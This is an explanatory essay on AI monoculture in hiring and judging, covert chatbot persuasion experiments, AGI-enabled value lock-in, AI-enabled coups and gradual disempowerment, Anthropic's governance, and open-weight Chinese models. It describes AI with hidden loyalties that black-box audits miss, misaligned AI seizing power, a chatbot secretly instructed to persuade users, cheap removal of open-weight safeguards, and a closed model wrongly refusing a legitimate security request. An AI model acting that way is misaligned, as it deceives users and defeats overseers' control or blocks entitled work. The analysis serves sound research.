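Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of good applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same model, the chance is 30%. Each employer makes the same number of mistakes either way, and good applicants still receive three wrongful rejections on average. But with one model, 70% of good applicants receive none and 30% receive ten.

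Human employers seem to make hiring decisions almost independently of one another. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reanalyses an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, and finds that assuming independence accurately predicts how many applicants were rejected by every company. Hiring software from pymetrics produced a different pattern. Some of its models screened applicants for several employers, so one rejection automatically led to another. Even where employers used different pymetrics models, some applicants were rejected everywhere. To be 99.9% sure of at least one acceptance, applicants would need to submit 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

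Language models may do the same. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if each employer had chosen independently at random. Some of those rejected may have been unsuited to the job.

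*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that a candidate rejected by one firm won't necessarily be rejected by all, because firms still have jobs to fill. Once the top candidate accepts a job, the next firm moves down the list. The same number of people find work, although they may be different people.

Kim and colleagues found that a shared model could help applicants. In a second simulation, 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants. When all the firms used the same model, the successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because the same people received several offers and could choose. The advantage of applying widely also shrank, which helps people who lack the time to apply everywhere. When firms chose at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to be hired as someone who sent one. With a shared model, that person was only about twice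 as likely to be hired.

These simulations cover a single round of hiring. If employers kept the same model for ten years, it would rank the same people too low every year, while employers judging independently would give them a new chance with each application. The harm would be worse if the model underrated a whole group. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of exclusion, and contrasts this with an earlier study in which racial discrimination varied widely among human employers. Applicants can more easily avoid discrimination by applying elsewhere when it varies in this way than when all employers use the same biased model.

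### How alike the models are

Concentration among suppliers makes monoculture more likely, but even competing suppliers may sell models with the same weaknesses. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models tested on another set of questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

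Some of this similarity may come from the questions, since a wrong option can tempt anyone, and a class of students would probably share many mistakes too. Shared mistakes still matter to someone who uses one model to check another. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The best model scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct models were sometimes outvoted.

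*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI models used as judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges.

Across 67 models, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models sometimes failed on the same open-ended problem but almost never on the same multiple-choice question, even when both versions tested the same science. With only a few options, at least one of so many models may guess correctly. Most real work is closer to the open-ended version, so multiple-choice tests could make relying on a backup model look safer than it is.

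Similarity is harder to measure when a question has no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and used software to score how close the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

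Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Two answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a thief, score about 0.7 for similarity because they share a subject and a style. Depending on the method, 20–32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same request does not explain all of the similarity.

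Neither study compares the models' answers with people's, and the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might converge on it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people, but suspected that AI had written most of them. They also found that rewording the request, for example by telling the model to write like a poet with startling imagery, made the answers more varied, though it did not clearly produce more distinct ideas. Users can therefore partly control how varied the answers are. But people who never change their default search engine are unlikely to experiment with prompts, so the developer's defaults will matter most.

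### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Similar answers entrench opinions only if people believe them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change opinions during ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a guaranteed payment from the government, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

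The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert arguments had a barely detectable effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income and did so in only 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy, 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned. Among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was twice as large but still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users also rated the covert version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so companies have a commercial reason not to try covert persuasion.

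These results are compatible with the much larger effects in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), where AI beat champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. Those experiments guaranteed that a persuasive conversation took place. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI is persuading people on that scale outside experiments.

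The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly shift public opinion by editing a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence against the feedback loop. The covert chatbot argued against users' existing opinions, while the loop would reinforce them, and reinforcing opinions may be easier than changing them. The experiment also did not involve retraining the model on users' changed opinions. A small average change can also hide large changes in a few people. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of data on repeated human–AI interaction, found that many reported beliefs did not change, while a smaller number changed more strongly.

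### Temporary similarity and lasting entrenchment

The simplest way to tell whether a practice has become entrenched is to remove the model. Suppose 80% of doctors' letters recommend a two-week appointment when a model drafts them. If the share falls to 60% without the model, the doctors were only following the draft. If it stays at 80%, the model has changed what they prefer.

Two experiments suggest that a model's influence can last after people stop using it, though neither covers more than a few weeks. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days. The ChatGPT users had better ideas while they had access to it. This advantage disappeared when they worked without it, but their ideas remained more alike. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which gave some of them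 a favourable account of social media. About 60% of the effect on their opinions remained three weeks later.

Similarity between models may also disappear as better ones replace today's. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) points out that earlier studies of creative work each covered a single point in time, so they could not show whether similarity would fade or compound. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that greater accuracy alone will not make models more varied, although more accurate models make fewer mistakes to share.

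Entrenchment also requires that people stop responding to new evidence. In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, people stop responding because early errors outweigh everything learned later. Real doctors, however, read medical journals, and a trial showing that four weeks was better for patients could change their minds despite all the letters. Worries about value lock-in concern moral and political opinions, which are harder to correct because no trial can settle them. Even in medicine, running the trial would be difficult if no hospital still offered four-week appointments. And if insurers and examiners had adopted two weeks and staffing plans were built around it, replacing the AI model would change little, because the practice would no longer depend on it.

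## The argument that AI could make lock-in last for centuries

Even if every hospital in a country settles on two-week appointments, the doctors who prefer them will eventually retire, and their successors may disagree. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove this source of change in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, a paper dated October 2022 on the website of Forethought, a research organisation. They argue that a group in control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can do, could keep one set of values in force for millions of years.

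The philosopher William MacAskill restates and extends the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He uses the earlier paper's definition, under which a feature of society becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. Value lock-in happens when everyone with power holds values from a much narrower range than before and is very unlikely to adopt any others.

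After value lock-in, there may be nobody left who wants a change, whereas the hypothetical hospital preferred another model but could not afford to switch. MacAskill thinks a future dictator could design AI citizens, and perhaps choose the preferences of people's children, so that the population sincerely supported the regime. Values could also become fixed without a dictator, if people learned to alter their own minds and made themselves permanently certain of a religion or political ideology.

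### Storing, enforcing and defending a set of goals

The argument begins with the fact that a computer can copy an AI model's parameters exactly. If a fire destroys one data centre, copies elsewhere survive, and engineers can compare them to find and correct errors. A written constitution can also last for centuries, but judges come to read the same words differently. MacAskill suggests storing an AI that understands the constitution and consulting it in every dispute, as if the Supreme Court could question the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton.

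Storage does not depend on solving alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, because an exact copy preserves a badly aligned AI as well as a well-aligned one. It also requires little force beyond what is needed to keep a few copies safe.

Enforcement is much harder. Rulers have always needed soldiers, judges and successors, any of whom might disagree with them. In MacAskill's version, the ruler trains an AGI to enforce the constitution and gives it the power to do so. Every military and police AI must also obey the constitution and stop anyone from building AIs that don't. Because AIs that learn from experience might change their goals, operators periodically reload the original AGI and use it to check the others.

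This argument assumes that developers can give an AGI a complicated goal, confirm that it has that goal and keep the goal stable while the AGI learns. The goal need not be good, since a reliable alignment method would work as well for a dictator as for a democracy. If alignment failed, an AI might take power for its own purposes, and those might also last, although nobody would have chosen them.

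Defending the system requires control of force. In the simplest case, a single country, company or alliance dominates the world militarily. Rival countries might instead sign a treaty that AIs on both sides enforce, but each country would have to inspect the other's military AIs and confirm that they would obey the treaty. To do this, researchers would need to understand the inside of a model far better than they do now. Alternatively, defence might become so much easier than attack that each power could keep what it had. Castles and trenches once gave defenders such an advantage, but new ways of attacking ended it each time.

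### What past purges show

MacAskill gives historical examples of how hard rulers have tried to entrench their values. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics and outlawed the Mass. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people between 1936 and 1938, and in the 1970s Pol Pot's government abolished religion in Cambodia.

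These cases are good evidence of motive, but most of the rulers failed to make their values last. The crusade destroyed Catharism but did not prevent the Reformation three centuries later. Mary's policy ended when she died and her half-sister succeeded her. A Vietnamese invasion removed Pol Pot from power in 1979.

MacAskill claims that AI could prevent both of these endings. A ruler who never died, or who handed power to an exact digital copy, would have no successor with other ideas, and a ruler with overwhelming military power would have no invader to fear. In one thought experiment, Stalin fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That figure is a personal judgement,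 not derived from data.

### The arithmetic of survival

How long such a regime would last depends on its yearly chance of ending. If that chance is p and never changes, the chance of surviving n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of ending | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Even chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 years |
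| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 years |
| 0.00007% | 99.99% | 99.9% | about 1 million years |

A regime with a 0.1% chance of ending each year would be extraordinarily stable, but it would probably not last a thousand years. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, a regime would have to keep its yearly chance of ending below about 0.00007%, or one in 1.4 million.

AI would have to do much less to make lock-in last for centuries than to make it last a million years. Suppose that each year a regime has a 0.5% chance of losing to a rival, a 0.3% chance of falling to a revolt, a 0.15% chance of getting a successor who abandons its values and a 0.05% chance of collapsing through some accident. These risks add up to about 1% a year, which gives the regime an even chance of lasting 69 years. If AI removed every danger except accidents, the regime would have an even chance of lasting nearly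 1,400 years. To give it an even chance of lasting a million years, AI would also have to make accidents about 700 times rarer.

The risk may also fall over time, if a regime uses its years in power to make itself safer. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years uses them to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. If it has a 5% chance of failing in each period, regardless of the period's length, it has a 42% chance of surviving 17 periods, or 1.3 million years. If it instead had a 5% chance of failing every 10 years, it would have a 50% chance of lasting about 135 years. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that each secure period lets the government secure one twice as long, and there is no clear precedent for that.

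Nobody knows the yearly risk that such a regime would end, and this uncertainty makes very long survival more likely than the average risk would suggest. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 0.00001%. The average is about 0.09%, and a regime facing that risk every year would have practically no chance of surviving a million years. But if the lower figure is correct, the regime has a 90% chance of surviving that long, so the overall chance is about 9%. To dismiss the possibility, a sceptic therefore needs a reason to think that extreme stability is almost impossible, not just unlikely.

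### Seizing power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group might gain this kind of control. Today anyone who wants to seize power needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and their refusal is one of the main protections against a coup. If AI could do their jobs, coup leaders would need far fewer people to cooperate.

One danger is that a head of government, or the leaders of an AI company, could have exclusive access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at military planning and hacking. They could put a huge number of copies to work on a plan while their opponents relied on human staff and older models. The Pentagon was not in that position in 2026, since several companies had models about as good as Claude.

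Another danger is hidden loyalty, in which an AI appears to serve an institution but secretly favours a person or group. An army might deploy such a system widely and discover the loyalty only in a crisis. Opacity makes this more plausible because auditors with only black-box access can miss a planted objective, as one team did in the auditing experiment.

Both dangers require AI that acts much more independently than a program that summarises reports, and governments that let it replace the people who might refuse an illegal order. This leaves time for precautions. Davidson and colleagues propose rules against using AI to help seize power, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider access to the strongest systems so that no small group has them to itself. After a successful coup, the new rulers would also have to make their hold on power last, perhaps by the gradual steps MacAskill describes.

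### Losing influence without a coup

People might also lose control without anyone taking it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve human interests reasonably well partly because they cannot run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Governments need workers to tax and soldiers who will follow orders. People therefore have influence through their work and spending as well as their votes.

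If AI did most of the work, much of that influence would disappear. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. Strikes would lose their force, and workers would lose the wages that give them power as consumers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which depends less on taxpayers because it has income from sources such as oil.

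A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government replaces lost wages with a monthly payment. People can still buy what they need, but the government could threaten to stop paying its critics. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich and well governed but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Elections might continue in either case.

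The comparison with oil states supports only part of this argument. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large new source of state income. But Norway still needs its workers' labor and taxes, so it does not show what would happen in a state that needed neither.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The Writers Guild of America made AI an issue in its 2023 contract dispute. Jedlička expects the skilled professionals whose jobs AI now threatens to be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

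The Luddites did not stop the machines, however, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts often didn't last. Strikes also lose their power when AI can do the strikers' jobs, and riots lose theirs when AI can help the police predict them. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while employers and governments still need the people resisting.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing income from AI and measuring how much of the economy AI controls. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because a country that adopts them may fall behind one that does not. They say nobody has a plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

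### Control designed to last at Anthropic

Company voting rules are a much more modest example of control designed to last. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026 with five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each public share carries one vote. The seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei, hold a single Class F share through a separate company. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that this share gives them 50.1% of the voting power, so all the public investors together can't outvote them. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which Lichtenberg reported they can do without losing their majority.

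The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the founders, elects most of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

The Irish Times (2026) reports in *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* that Anthropic is expected to ask investors for patience during its first years as a public company while it spends billions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's structure could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, but also leaves a few people to decide how others may use Claude.

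Founder control lapses once the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days. The trust would then largely run Anthropic. If each founder had a 5% chance of leaving each year, independently of the others, founder control would last a little over 20 years on average. The trust's powers have no end date, but they can be amended.

The structure also gives the founders control of only a company, not a society. For example, their majority would not have helped them resist the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The founders can also retire or change their minds. An AGI that enforced a fixed constitution would not have these weaknesses, so Anthropic's voting rules are poor evidence of how long such a system could last.

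### Rivals, drift, error and invention

Some people who take the argument seriously also have doubts about it. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, devoted *Weak point in “most important century”* to lock-in. He called his main discussion of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it was supported only by informal notes by Riedel, not by a detailed technical report. Riedel, Finnveden and Shulman have since made the case in much more detail, but nobody can test it on a society that has AGI.

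The most obvious obstacle to worldwide lock-in is rivalry between powers. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to keep regulating and adopting AI differently, so one would have to dominate the others or all of them would have to agree. MacAskill replies that AI that speeds up its own development could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Leads among released models have been shrinking, so there is little sign of this so far.

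The economist Robin Hanson adds, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that even a power that dominated the Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This is a reason not to say that lock-in would last forever, but it doesn't address the risk of lock-in over the next thousand years.

Drift is hard to prevent even if the regime can reload the original AGI. Suppose a constitution gives every citizen one vote, and 300 years later people can make digital copies of themselves. The stored AGI has to decide whether each copy gets a vote, a question its designers never considered. It may judge badly unless it learns about the new world, but learning may also change its goals, and then it would no longer be a fixed standard for checking other AGIs. The regime could not keep every detail of its values, but it might still keep them within a narrow range,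 which is all that the paper's definition of lock-in requires.

Keeping many copies protects the AGI against fire, but any mistake in its goals would be in every copy. A serious mistake might bring the regime down. A less serious one might last as long as the regime, and people would live for centuries under a rule that nobody intended.

New inventions can also upset a balance of power. MacAskill answers that invention will slow as society approaches "technological maturity", when it has discovered nearly everything it can. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. The comparison shows that long instability can end in stability, but it gives no reason to think that society will stabilize too. Until technology matures, each major discovery could give a rival or a rebel a new way to win.

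### When lasting commitments are desirable

Some commitments should last. Few people would want a ban on slavery to expire. MacAskill points to the founders of the United States, whose constitution has helped liberal values survive in modified form for about 250 years. Anyone who fears a future fascist government has a reason to entrench liberal values now, although a fascist who fears liberalism could use the same reasoning to entrench fascism. The constitution also shows how entrenchment can go wrong. It originally protected slavery, which Americans abolished by amendment only as a civil war was ending.

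Hanson objects that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power might also stop change for good. Giving commitments an end date would partly address this risk. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series to which MacAskill's essay belongs, includes "explicitly temporary commitments" among its ways of keeping options open. For example, a treaty on military AI might expire every 20 years unless its members renewed it. Even with a 90% chance of renewal each time, it would have only a 48% chance of surviving its first seven renewals. Expiry would be a disadvantage if the treaty were preventing a war, so the right length depends on how bad it would be to keep a mistaken rule compared with losing a good one.

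### What supplier lock-in contributes

Ordinary supplier lock-in provides little support for the claim that AI could make lock-in last for centuries. The Post Office has been slow to replace Horizon, but nobody plans to keep it for ever, and nobody could use force to stop the Post Office from leaving. The Pentagon replaced most of its use of Claude in about six months. A customer can end supplier lock-in by spending enough money, but money would not help people if an AI-run police force stopped them from changing their government. Only claims about AGI and control of force can connect supplier lock-in to this political kind.

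Supplier lock-in could still make a seizure of power easier. Korinek and Vipra warn that if companies achieve AGI, concentration in the market for models could become an "unprecedented accumulation of power", because models could then do the work of the whole economy. Slow switching would also matter more, because a coup can be over in days and even a quick change of supplier can take six months. If a country's police and army depended on one model that turned out to favour a faction, they could not replace it in time unless they already had a tested alternative without the same hidden loyalty.

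Lock-in to work practices probably matters more for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that AI may take over, even before AI can do the work. A hospital whose younger doctors have never written a discharge letter could teach them to within a few years. If a country lost similar experience in its courts, ministries and armed forces, it would have few people left to do the training, and it might need AI systems to check whether it could safely stop using them.

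## Models with downloadable weights and public models

An organisation can lose access to a closed model if the supplier or the supplier's government cuts it off. An open-weight model largely removes that risk, because nobody else can switch off a copy that runs on the user's own machines. Governments can also fund models or computing centres themselves. But users of a downloaded model may still rely on its developer for new versions, and by late 2026 many of the best open-weight models came from China. In November two committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives warned that American companies were becoming dependent on these Chinese models.

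### What a downloaded copy allows

A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer raises prices, goes bankrupt or withdraws it from sale. Users can also choose where to run it. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers after three days because demand was so high. Moonshot released the weights later that month, which let other companies run the model and sell access to it. Moving from one of these hosts to another would save the hypothetical hospital most of the £250,000 cost of testing, provided the new host ran the same version and had not compressed it to save memory.

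An exact copy also helps in a dispute, because an investigator can rerun the task on the version that produced the answer, even years later.

Users can retrain an open-weight model for their own work or to stop it refusing legitimate requests. During a test, an OpenAI system broke into the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, Hugging Face first asked an American closed model to analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as hacking. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), on its own machines.

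### What the download leaves out

A model's weights don't show what data it was trained on. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reserves the term "fully open-source" for models whose developers also release the code and training data. Some prominent developers of open-weight models score poorly on disclosure.

A downloaded model does not improve by itself, and its developer may stop releasing new versions. People have predicted since early 2025 that the Chinese government would end open releases. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability". If the releases stopped, companies could keep the models they have but would eventually want better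 ones from another developer.

The largest models also need expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, so just holding them in memory would require 14 chips with 200 gigabytes each. Someone also has to maintain the machines, install security updates and test any changes. Suppose all this would cost the hospital £280,000 a year, while a host that shares its machines among many customers charges £60,000. The hospital should then pay the host and keep a copy of the weights in case it has to move.

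### How far the best open models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on an index from Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November.

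Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap in hacking of six to seven months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found gaps of four and five months for two Chinese models on a set of narrow hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests.

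The choice of test explains some of the variation. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or by accident. Three months is therefore probably an optimistic estimate for a user with unusual work. All these comparisons leave out stronger models that companies have not released.

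A lag of several months matters little if the older level of performance is good enough. Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, announced that it was replacing Claude Sonnet with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash to save money, according to the Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*. The delivery company DoorDash divides its code reviews between models, sending simpler ones to the open-weight Kimi K2.6 and harder ones to Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*.

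### American companies and Chinese models

The two chairmen, both Republicans, published their findings on 20 November 2026 in a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China. They had spent seven months on case studies of DoorDash, the rental platform Airbnb, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Their announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), says they also considered whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

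Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Sales figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely American firms use these models.

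An open-weight model can become part of a closed product. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. Anyone can inspect that model's weights, but this did not help Cursor's customers while they didn't know what Composer 2 was built on.

The chairmen found that American developers offered no alternative with the same combination of price, performance and flexibility. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports their findings that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading website for open models, and that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Downloads are a poor measure of dependence, since an engineer may download a model, try it once and delete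 it. DoorDash's running costs are better evidence, though $5,000 is a small sum for a large company.

The chairmen also argued that Beijing wants this dependence. They quoted researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and noted that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. This matches what economists expect of a supplier that discounts first and recovers the money later. But that strategy works less well with downloadable weights, because a customer can normally keep using an old version under its original licence. The supplier can charge only for newer models, and several Chinese companies compete to provide them.

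### Replacing software and replacing radio equipment

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing established Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. They based this warning on the case of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. A House committee called their equipment a threat in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay to remove it.

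Congress first gave the programme $1.9 billion, but the approved cost came to about $5 billion. In December 2024, Congress let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, borrow up to another $3.08 billion to fund it fully, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Announces Additional Congressional Funding*.

Removal was slow even with the extra money. Many companies faced an FCC deadline of 8 May 2026, but a week earlier the FCC gave 26 companies more time. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) attributes the delays partly to supply problems and permits. Its *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) reports that companies had finished 53 of 126 projects by June, up from 13 six months earlier. More than half the projects were still unfinished 14 years after the first warning, though much of that time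 passed before Congress acted or provided enough money.

The chairmen's evidence about AI suggests a shorter process. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, and said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. The chairmen wrote that replacing such models "can take months of work". DoorDash had a reason to understate its dependence, but the Pentagon also needed about six months to replace most of its use of Claude.

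Radio equipment takes longer to replace than a model because every site needs physical work. A phone company with 200 towers must order equipment, get permits and send a crew to each tower while keeping the network running. A company with 200 servers running the same model can test a replacement once and copy it to all of them, but if it has built 200 different products on the model, it may have to test each one. The work of replacing a model therefore depends more on how many different uses it has than on how many machines run it. Different companies can also replace their models at the same time without competing for tower crews.

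But models are harder to find than radios. As the chairmen pointed out, someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product without disclosing its origin. A hospital's scheduling software might include a language tool that the vendor bought from another firm, which had made it by adapting Qwen. Removing every Chinese model in the country could take years if nobody knew where they were. The comparison with Huawei therefore supports keeping records more than it supports expecting every replacement to be slow.

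### A narrower ban and its critics

The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want the government to support American open-weight models, set a standard for recording where models come from, and introduce an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product. They also want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for exceptions. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that companies would ignore security to cut costs, which is an argument for rules rather than voluntary restraint.

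American officials had considered broader restrictions in the summer, and most of the published objections are to those. Nearly 200 start-ups said that cutting off Chinese models would destroy hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. The Atlantic Council argued that a ban could weaken American competition. Just Security proposed allowing any model that passed safety tests onto the market, regardless of its country of origin.

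The chairmen's proposal avoids some of these objections because it leaves Airbnb free to use Qwen for customer support. But it would still leave federal contractors with fewer suppliers, and a contractor might drop Chinese models everywhere to avoid running two systems. The case for the bill of materials is stronger because it would help customers find faulty or withdrawn models from any country. Cursor's users would also have learned about Moonshot from it, without being forbidden to use Moonshot's model.

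The committees accept that running a Chinese model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, but this does not remove faults in the model itself. The chairmen cited research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A company would have to test for that wherever it ran the model.

### The problem of misuse

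The US government was able to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 in June, but no government could do the same to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Honest users and criminals alike would keep their access to it. Anthropic argued in July that open-weight models can be more dangerous than closed ones because safeguards are hard to enforce, use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

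Removing an open-weight model's safeguards can be cheap. In one assessment, Zhipu's newest open-weight model at the time of the House investigation refused about 95% of harmful requests. After modifications costing an estimated $4,400, it refused only 3–6%. In October, Epoch AI reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

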